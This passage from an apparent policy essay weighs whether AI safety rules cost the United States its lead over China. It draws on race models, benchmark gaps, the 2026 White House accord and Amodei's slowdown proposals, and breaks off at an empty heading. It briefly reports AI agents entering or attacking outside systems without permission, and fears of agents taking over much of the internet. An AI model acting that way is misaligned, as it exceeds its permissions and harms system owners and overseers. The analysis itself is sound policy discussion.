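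Safety rules that delay useful systems also delay their benefits. Long, in *AI Is a Productivity Engine for the US Economy*, argues that the greatest risk for the United States is using AI too little. Long cites Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread adoption could add between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, with a midpoint of 1.5. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, starting a year late would cost about $450 billion in output at the midpoint, and between $90 billion and $900 billion across the range, for each year that the country remained a year behind. These figures assume that the delay affects all use of AI. A rule that delayed only the newest models would cost much less, since firms could keep adopting existing ones.

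Long's own figures suggest that regulation is not the main obstacle to AI use in the United States. The country had no general AI law in 2025, yet it ranked only 24th in the world, with 28.3% of working-age people regularly using AI. The White House plan describes slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck. It attributes this to distrust or lack of understanding, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. Of these, only complex regulation is a complaint about too many rules, and better evidence of safety might help with the other two.

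The last argument is that governments would be writing rules before anyone understands the risks. Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor and a leader of Trump's AI task force, says in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and base regulation on it. The dispute over FLOPs shows how this can happen. A computing threshold that at first covers only the largest models will cover many ordinary ones a few years later unless someone keeps updating it.

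Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to government approval of models. Liability doesn't require officials to foresee what will go wrong, and it lets developers look for the cheapest precautions. It works less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. The administration's March framework would also narrow liability by stopping states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. A country can use both approaches. Europe has its AI Act, and its strict product liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

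### How long a lead lasts

All of these costs could be real without affecting which country leads. Abiri says the race argument works only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause a significant delay, and getting there first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys. Abiri thinks all three claims are false and has the most data on the first.

The best-known figures come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The top American model's rating was 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024 and only 1.7% higher in February 2025. These percentages are easier to interpret as shares of votes, because the ratings have no natural zero. At ratings of about 1,300, roughly where leading models stood, a 9.3% lead means winning about two-thirds of the votes, and a 1.7% lead means winning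 about 53%.

The gap closed even faster on two standard tests, falling during 2024 from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a set of mathematics problems. These figures probably exaggerate the convergence, because scores bunch together as the best models approach full marks.

Sacks's more recent estimate of six to nine months, from June 2026, agrees with Kahl and Mitre's view that China was months behind. If Chinese models had almost caught up by early 2025, either the gap has since widened again or people's votes on chatbot answers miss differences that appear in harder work. Either way, the two percent figure is a poor guide to the gap today, but the thirteen months before it show how quickly a gap can close.

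Abiri gives several reasons why leads in AI shrink. Following costs less than leading because better methods reduce the computing needed to match an older model. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell 280-fold in about two years, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million training a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, compared with about $100 million for American competitors, although its full development costs were probably much higher. Developers published nearly two thirds of new foundation models openly in 2023. Researchers also take their know-how with them when they change jobs, and 47% of top researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China.

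This evidence counts against the hope that a year of deregulation will produce a permanent lead, but it is less damaging to the claim that months matter. A three-month delay does more harm when a lead is short, because it uses up half of a six-month lead but only a twentieth of a five-year one. How much that matters depends on what a country gains from being six months ahead. If AI's net benefit grows by 25% a year and every country has to go through the same stages, a six-month head start makes a country's net benefit about 12% larger at any given time. That is worth having, but a fairly modest reduction in accidents could make up for losing it.

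Safety rules affect the lead between two countries only if they delay one more than the other. China has had binding rules for generative AI since July 2023, so its companies did most of their catching up on Chatbot Arena while they were subject to mandatory assessments and their American competitors were not. The Chinese companies might have caught up even faster without the assessments, and the rules are partly about political control. Still, it is hard to argue from this period that the more heavily regulated country falls behind.

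### When AI speeds up AI research

A good reply to Abiri is that a small lead could matter much more in future than it did in 2024. If AI does a growing share of AI research, better models will produce still better ones sooner. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for an American "sprint to superintelligence" to get there before China.

Measurements of AI's progress make this argument harder to dismiss. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 METR estimated that the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 they had doubled faster, roughly every four months.

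At the faster rate, a lead of six to nine months equals 1.5 to 2.3 doublings. If Chinese models followed the same curve that far behind, American models would handle tasks about three to five times as long. At the slower rate, those tasks would be only about twice as long. So a lead of the same number of months can become more valuable when progress speeds up.

Suppose that AI research keeps accelerating, so that a country's AI takes six months to double in ability, then five, then four, three, two and one. A rival follows the same path six months later.

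| Months since the leader started | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 15 | 8 | 3.0 | 2.6 times |
| 18 | 16 | 4.8 | 3.4 times |
| 21 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |

The leader is never more than six months ahead, but its advantage grows from twofold to eightfold. If it had spent three of those months on safety tests that its rival skipped, its advantage would be only fourfold when it reached the same level. Someone who believes in this kind of acceleration can therefore accept everything Abiri says about how quickly rivals catch up and still think a few months could be decisive.

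The lead can grow in months as well only if the leader has something the rival can't get by waiting. Computing power is the obvious candidate. Abiri points out that America's roughly tenfold advantage did not stop China from catching up in 2024. That advantage could matter more once chips are used to run AI researchers as well as to train models. Amodei wants to block chip exports to China, which would help preserve the advantage and, by his reasoning, give the United States more room to slow down.

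It is less clear how close AI research is to this kind of acceleration. The parts of the work that AI doesn't do limit how fast a company's research can go. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster, whereas if AI did 90% of it instantly, research would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, once AI could do nearly all of the work.

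On the other hand, the shorter doubling time since 2024 suggests that progress has already sped up. AI may not have been the cause, and a leader might not be able to keep such gains to itself. But if progress keeps accelerating, months will matter more than they did in the period that Abiri's figures cover. There would also be less time to find out whether each new model is safe, which would increase the risk of skipping tests as well as the competitive disadvantage of doing them.

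### The accord and its deadlines

In 2026 the administration began to accept more oversight than its earlier statements suggested. In May it was reportedly considering a working group to oversee pre-release testing of powerful models. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, calling this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". An executive order on advanced AI followed on June 1. The next day OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Curi reports that by October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through a voluntary process.

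The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, went further. Trump and the six companies signed it on September 29, after several of them had disclosed that their models had got into outside systems without permission. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers that companies should establish:

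1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work.
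4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The law requires none of this, although Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making it mandatory. Kupor and other officials told Curi that audits and reports to the board could be about as effective as traditional government oversight, because of their consequences under securities law. Presumably they mean that directors who learn of a serious failure and mislead investors about it can be sued. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker if nobody outside the company sees the audit.

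The accord came without dates, but on December 3 the White House announced some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

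Some people will see the accord as an admission that safety and leadership go together. An administration that had called safety a distraction asked its most important companies to submit to outside checks, then set deadlines two months later. It still insisted that the United States must win the race, so it evidently didn't expect the checks to make the country lose. The midterm elections had also passed by December, which makes it less likely that the whole effort was meant to win votes. The 2025 plan had already said that the United States could make fuller use of AI in national security if researchers learned to explain and control it better.

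The other interpretation is that the accord is meant to calm the public. Kupor said that the task force had to show Americans that AI "is good" and that it took their anxieties seriously, which is more about public opinion than about danger from AI. Trump had dismissed the warnings two weeks before the signing and told the companies to police themselves. The administration is also divided, so officials may have supported the accord for different reasons. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that might slow development.

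The accord is also more consistent with the administration's earlier position than either interpretation suggests. In Paris, Vance mainly criticized regulation, and most of the drawbacks described above come from legal duties. Voluntary audits avoid the wait for a regulator's approval and the risk of writing the wrong rules into law. By signing, the administration accepted that a country can do some safety work and still lead, but not that safer systems would put it further ahead. Its view will be better tested if an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that a company is about to release. Under the accord, the company is expected to fix the fault but doesn't have to delay the release until it has.

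## The case that rivalry lowers safety for every country

An American company that holds back a faulty model bears the full burden of the delay but gets only part of the benefit, because the accident it prevents might have hurt people anywhere, including in China. Governments face the same problem when they decide how strictly to regulate AI. Some writers therefore think of safety as a condition that countries share, like clean air, rather than an asset that one country owns. Each country wants the others to be careful but can gain by being slightly less careful itself. If they all do this, they end up with more dangerous systems and roughly the same positions in the race.

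Something similar has happened with other technologies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft on races between states, describes how criminals stole cyberweapons developed by the US government and used them on people around the world. Pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. President Eisenhower secretly authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This improved the odds of stopping an invasion, but he knew that it also increased the danger to everyone of an unintended nuclear war.

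### Abiri's three premises

Abiri calls the AI version of this "mutually assured deregulation" and criticizes the belief that a country should drop safety oversight, win the race and fix any problems later. Other critics question whether there is a race at all. Abiri instead argues that deregulation would bring the security its supporters promise only if three premises were true.

Abiri rejects the premise that a lead would last, because Chinese models caught up so quickly. Abiri also disputes the premise that safety rules hold developers back a great deal, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Most of the research behind this argument concerns pollution, however. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to innovate, which can offset some or all of the cost. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre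 and Misato Sato concluded that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Abiri also says that environmental standards created the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, which overstates their role, since both companies also had generous government support. The comparison may not carry over to AI, because fitting a filter mainly costs a chemical plant money, while waiting for approval delays an AI developer.

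Contrary to the last premise, Abiri expects that getting ahead without safeguards would make a country less secure on balance. Cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation are the most immediate threats. Later, AI could help groups with modest funding make biological weapons, and countries racing towards AGI could eventually deploy systems that nobody can control. Deregulation would remove some defences against these threats, such as developers' liability, tests of what models can do and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

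Abiri's points about leads and security support each other, because dangerous abilities spread as quickly as useful ones. But that spread also limits what one country's rules can achieve. If a Chinese company released a model that could help design a virus, strict testing in the United States would not keep that model from anyone. The argument is therefore stronger for rules that several countries share, and for defences that work no matter who built the model. DNA screening is one such defence, since a supplier can refuse a suspicious order without knowing which AI helped to write it.

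Abiri thinks the American and Chinese governments each use the other as a reason for lenient regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America should outrace China and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the lead in core AI technologies, and Chinese regulators later dropped blanket licensing from their 2023 rules. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Abiri admits that the evidence about China is circumstantial, because Beijing does not debate such rules in public. The final rules also still required the assessment that delayed Baidu's chatbot.

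### How a lead produces safety

Several researchers have built mathematical models of these races. Many of the models start from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the report's model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

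A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. If its enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if its enmity is 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two countries each know how capable the other is. Let *d* be the leader's advantage in capability, *s* its safety and *e* the enmity between them. A short derivation shows how careful the leader can be.

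1. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s* and nothing otherwise. That is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To win instead, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Its AI then works with about that probability, so winning is worth *s* − *d*.
3. Cutting safety to win therefore pays only if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

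The leader can raise its safety as far as *d*/*e*. If it goes any higher, the runner-up will cut corners to overtake it. Safety is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*, as Armstrong and colleagues give it.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. At half enmity, the leader's safety is 0.4, because the runner-up benefits somewhat from the leader's success and is less willing to risk a disaster to prevent it.

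| Leader's advantage | Safety at enmity 1 | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In this model, as in Amodei's reasoning about China, safety results from a country's lead and does not create it. A country that took the same precautions without the same lead would lose to a less careful one.

In the model, if each country's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average risk of disaster for two countries at full enmity is 67%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 42%. With five countries at full enmity, it is 83%. The risk is lower when countries gain less by skipping precautions. If capabilities range from 0 to 3, so that capability usually decides the winner, two countries at full enmity face a 30% risk. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to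 measure capability and safety on the same scale.

One limitation is the assumption that the runner-up can respond only by cutting its own safety. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) cites a warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming lead could then be more dangerous than a moderate one.

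### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its level of safety only once. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, two states repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state tends to wait if it is far behind or could accept its rival's victory. The dangerous case is a hostile state that is close enough to win, but only by cutting corners. If that state catches up, the risk falls because it no longer has to gamble, whereas in the earlier model a smaller lead always meant less safety. China could be in the hostile state's position if it is only months behind and relations are bad enough.

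Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose a state is using a modest system with a 2% risk of disaster because a more powerful one would carry a 20% risk. If researchers reduce the larger risk to 8%, the state may switch to the powerful system, raising the actual risk from 2% to 8%. Further safety improvements reduce the danger once the technology is safe enough, but more enmity between states never does.

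Researchers also disagree about whether secrecy makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. In the example with two bitter rivals, the risk is then 50% instead of 67%. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also a working draft, attribute this result to the model's assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. If luck also plays a large part, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, and it is often safer for rivals to know each other's strength than for each to know only its own. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard, although those who learn that they are level may compete harder.

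In Emery and colleagues' model, the loser's systems can also cause disasters. This increases the risk, partly because each side relies on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. The assumption is probably more realistic, since a country that comes second will still be running powerful AI.

Governments can also influence a race through the price of computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a race in which each competitor buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. The effect on safety depends on how strongly safety responds to computing power (α), how strongly performance does (β), and how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable (θ). If a developer multiplies the computing power it uses for both by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by *c* to the power α − θβ.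 With α and β both at 0.5, doubling the computing power improves the odds by 19% if θ is 0.5 but worsens them by 29% if θ is 2. Expensive chips therefore make a race between equally matched developers safer only if systems become harder to make safe quickly enough as their performance improves.

A small subsidy to just one competitor can make the race more dangerous, but a large enough one makes that competitor so secure that it can spend heavily on safety, and the risk approaches zero. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. A country that also profits from every improvement in its AI may keep spending on performance after its rivals have given up. American limits on chip sales to China raise a rival's costs instead, but the same reasoning suggests that a modest advantage in computing power may not improve safety.

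Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, but beyond a critical number of firms they make it more dangerous. Past that number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative value for them on average. As Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

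### Whether a shared danger restrains anyone

An example with illustrative numbers shows when fear of disaster might stop a race. Suppose working AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 0 to the other, while a disaster is worth −100 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| What a country does | Its expected gain if the risk of disaster is 40% | Its expected gain if the risk is 60% |
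|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 0 | 0 |
| Builds AGI alone | 20 | −20 |
| Races against its rival | −10 | −40 |
| Holds back while its rival builds | −40 | −60 |

At a 40% risk, a country does better by building whether or not its rival does, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and researchers at RAND used it in 2025 to model the AGI race. At a 60% risk, it is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because a country wants to build only if it expects its rival to. Both can then hold back, as long as each believes the other will too.

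The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual label, which matters because the remedies differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, only a penalty or a reward can stop a country from building. If the risk is 60%, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough. But both governments have to believe the risk is that high, because one that puts it at 10% will build anyway.

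A country that is confident of winning may also prefer to race. If it had an 80% chance of coming first, racing at a 40% risk would be worth 8 to it, compared with 0 if both countries held back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) raises this objection and answers that even the current leader can't be sure of winning, and that AI's capabilities tend to advance faster than anyone can check its safety. This answer is sensible, but it would not persuade a government that feels sure of its lead.

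*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the risk of a disaster shared by everyone has no effect on the decision to race. As the last two rows of the table show, once the rival is building, the chance of disaster is the same whether or not a country joins in, so only the chance of winning affects its choice.

This stops being true if a country's own restraint reduces the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and more likely the further ahead it gets. A leader that pauses therefore makes itself safer too. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they slow to the pace of safety research without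 any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose that racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and that safety research moves at half that speed. Slowing to that pace costs each firm 10 points of growth, so if racing carries a constant risk of disaster, they are better off slowing down together once that risk exceeds about 10% a year. Each firm also has to resist pulling ahead on its own, which is harder the longer it can keep new capabilities secret, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

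### Whether safety always costs performance

Nearly all these models assume a trade-off between safety and performance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is "faster and easier" to develop AGI without regard for safety. People who think safety helps a country lead reject this assumption, at least as a general rule. If safe systems sell better or spread faster, a developer can raise its score by being careful, and the race no longer pushes safety down.

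Jensen and colleagues allow for this possibility. In their model, the cost of safety can be small or even negative, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. But buyers reward only the safety that protects them. A car owner gains a lot from a car that doesn't crash, while a firm that uses AI for its accounts gains almost nothing from a slightly lower chance of a worldwide disaster. Both views may therefore be right, since competition could make AI more reliable at everyday work and still leave developers spending too little on preventing rare catastrophes.

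Amodei thinks that competition can improve the second kind of safety too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract talented people and other companies copy them to compete for staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. This is the company's own account of its success. The process also depends on people being able to compare how careful employers are and choose between them, and far fewer people can choose in this way between an American laboratory and a Chinese one.

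### Pacing the frontier

Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was a response to the growing role of AI in building new AI and to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. An extra year or two of work on keeping AI under control would, he thought, greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

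1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments' help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

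Amodei would still let companies in democracies slow down only as much as their lead allows, because he fears projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard reports that Amodei expects those projects to take risks that American companies avoid, and to let China dominate democracies militarily if they succeed.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader should slow down by exactly its lead when there is full enmity. Its safety then equals its lead, and a rival that took no precautions would only tie. With less enmity, the leader can be more careful, because the rival would rather lose than take the risks needed to win. How far the United States can slow down therefore depends on both how far behind China is and how much risk China would take to overtake it. The rule also gives the runner-up no room to slow down, and once the leader has used up its lead, only an agreement can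 slow development further.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes limits but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could certainly benefit from freezing everyone's position. But the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that companies may have a less cynical reason to want common rules, which let them be careful without falling behind. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would remain a weapon under China's control.

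Amodei's November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation, with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on November 30 with a proposal that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

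They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks, because that can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

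This dispute over measurement matters for the plan because rivals have little reason to keep to an agreement if a laboratory can stay under the agreed limit while its AI systems get much better. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can restrain each other because each eventually sees how capable the other has become. American companies share a government that could force them to admit inspectors, but an agreement with China would need some other way to check compliance.

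### Washington and Beijing

Chinese officials and academics have argued that no country can win the AI race safely. A few days after Amodei's essay, the state-run Global Times published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which argued that the shared risks would remain even if one country won. In the same article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to build. China's Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering and said that "vicious competition" served no one's interest.

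The argument suits a country that is behind, and so do Xin's complaints that the United States might use AI governance to lock in its lead. It could still be correct, and it is consistent with much of what Abiri and the modellers say. But China has not slowed down either, so American officials have little reason to treat such statements as a promise of restraint.

During Xi's state visit to the United States in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's second essay applauds this move. Within days, however, Trump rejected calls for such cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He later announced "joint guardrails" in Shenzhen but gave no details.

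Sceptics doubt that any agreement to slow down would hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner called an international safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would find it much harder to tell from outside a data center whether it is training a forbidden model, and a country can copy a finished model in hours. The contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues also consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI, and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. In a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic instead argued that democracies should protect their large lead in computing power and avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

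Some forms of cooperation require less trust. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to enforce an agreement by threatening to sabotage the data centers of a country that breaks it, though this could go badly wrong if one side misread the other's actions. Jensen and colleagues cite research that suggests a trade modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some of its technology and the runner-up leaves the race. The trade works only if the two are not too close in the race, so the United States is unlikely to offer it to China now.

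Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue more modestly in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States can cooperate with China on containing AI incidents without trusting it, sharing its best models or slowing down. They reason that both countries lose if a cyberattack by runaway agents spreads through widely used software. A country that reports a failure embarrasses itself and may show attackers a weakness, but the other can benefit from the warning without having to verify much. However, a hotline for such warnings helps only after something has gone wrong, and both countries still have the same reasons to cut precautions beforehand.

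## How much safety requirements cost and delay

Safety tests cost very little compared with training a frontier model. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He estimates that similar work would cost a company such as OpenAI $25 million, given its higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or about 1%.

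Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, found a similar share when testing and training both cost far less. Wilson priced a good set of pre-release tests at $235,000, which was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), a longer report from Wilson's employer, the Center for AI Policy, put the cost at under 0.5%. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because Wilson priced one set of tests and Alexander priced a year of an organisation's work, but testing remained a tiny part of the total even as its price rose.

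These estimates are for light requirements on a few companies. As Alexander describes them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and report alarming results to the government. None of these requirements makes a company wait for a regulator's approval. Alexander expects campaigners to ask next for outside audits and for chips that report their location, and he thinks these might add another 1%.

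He compares these costs with America's tenfold advantage in computing power, which he thinks is worth one to two years. If every tenfold difference is worth the same time, a rule that multiplies training costs by *c* uses up log₁₀ *c* times that one to two years.

| Change | US advantage in computing power | Time lost if a tenfold advantage is worth one year | Time lost if it is worth two years |
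|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 1% to training costs | 9.9 times | 1.6 days | 3 days |
| Safety rules add 2% | 9.8 times | 3 days | 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 15 days | 30 days |
| Ten rules add 10% each | 3.9 times | 5 months | 10 months |
| The US sells advanced chips to China | 2 times | 8 months | 17 months |

Alexander concedes that his 1% estimate could be too low by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules together might tip a close race. By this reckoning they would cause a delay of five to ten months, which is no longer trivial. Chip sales would still do more damage. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that allowing them would cut the American advantage to about two to one. He finds it odd that David Sacks and others who warn that safety rules will make America lose the race have supported such sales.

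The money spent on complying with a safety rule can understate the delay it causes, though. A rule that kept a finished model off the market for a month would deprive the company of a month of sales and feedback. That delay is ten to twenty times as long as the one caused by a 1% rise in training costs. The conclusion that safety rules add almost no cost or delay therefore holds only if companies can test models without holding up their release.

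### Costs outside the testing budget

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the writer Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Scott Alexander's points but not his conclusion, because a company can't separate its safety tests from the rest of its work. Engineers have to coordinate with evaluators and lawyers, which slows each round of improvement. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thinks the strain it puts on the business is far greater than that. Talented young researchers may also avoid companies where they expect a lot of compliance work.

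The Facebook example shows how a large cost could go unnoticed, but not how large it is. The company's lawyers deal with much more than safety, and Krishnan grants that they presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth it. Alexander's 1% already includes an allowance for complexity and delay. The two writers disagree about whether that allowance is big enough, and neither has measured those effects.

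Krishnan also worries about a "ratchet", in which sensible rules create an apparatus that keeps growing, and cites financial regulation after 2008, aviation security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the US Food and Drug Administration. Alexander agrees that activists start small and ask for more later, but he argues that modest rules now could prevent much harsher ones after a disaster. Two of Krishnan's three examples fit Alexander's argument fairly well, since the rules on banks and airports grew after catastrophes.

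Alexander and Krishnan also disagree about whether safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that the same protection keeps out Chinese spies. Krishnan replies that companies already guard models worth billions, and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them. If Krishnan is right, better security is still useful but won't add much to the US lead.

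Krishnan lists five unknowns to show how much depends on the future one expects: how fast AI takes off, how hard it is to align with human aims, how many companies have the best systems, how much rules slow them, and how soon China catches up. With four possible settings for each, there are 1,024 combinations. A rule that slows the leader in a close race is a disaster if AI improves itself and the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything, but it does almost no harm if a large advantage in computing power decides the outcome. Krishnan doesn't put much weight on AI improving itself without people involved, and thinks most current proposals would not turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI". He also supports some of the duties on Alexander's list, including whistleblower protection and adversarial testing before release.

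Both writers worry more about laws that regulate the organisations using AI. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people must check for discrimination every year, notify everyone affected and let them appeal. Alexander fears that small organisations will give up on AI rather than comply, and he thinks China hopes to win on the use of AI. Krishnan adds that states have passed or proposed separate laws on deepfakes, training data and chatbots, each of which needs its own compliance work.

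Alexander gets a low figure partly by counting only long-term dangers, such as hostile superintelligence, as AI safety. But an AI system that wrongly denies people medical treatment also does serious harm, and rules to prevent that may apply to thousands of hospitals and insurers rather than five or six developers.

### Whether safety training weakens a model

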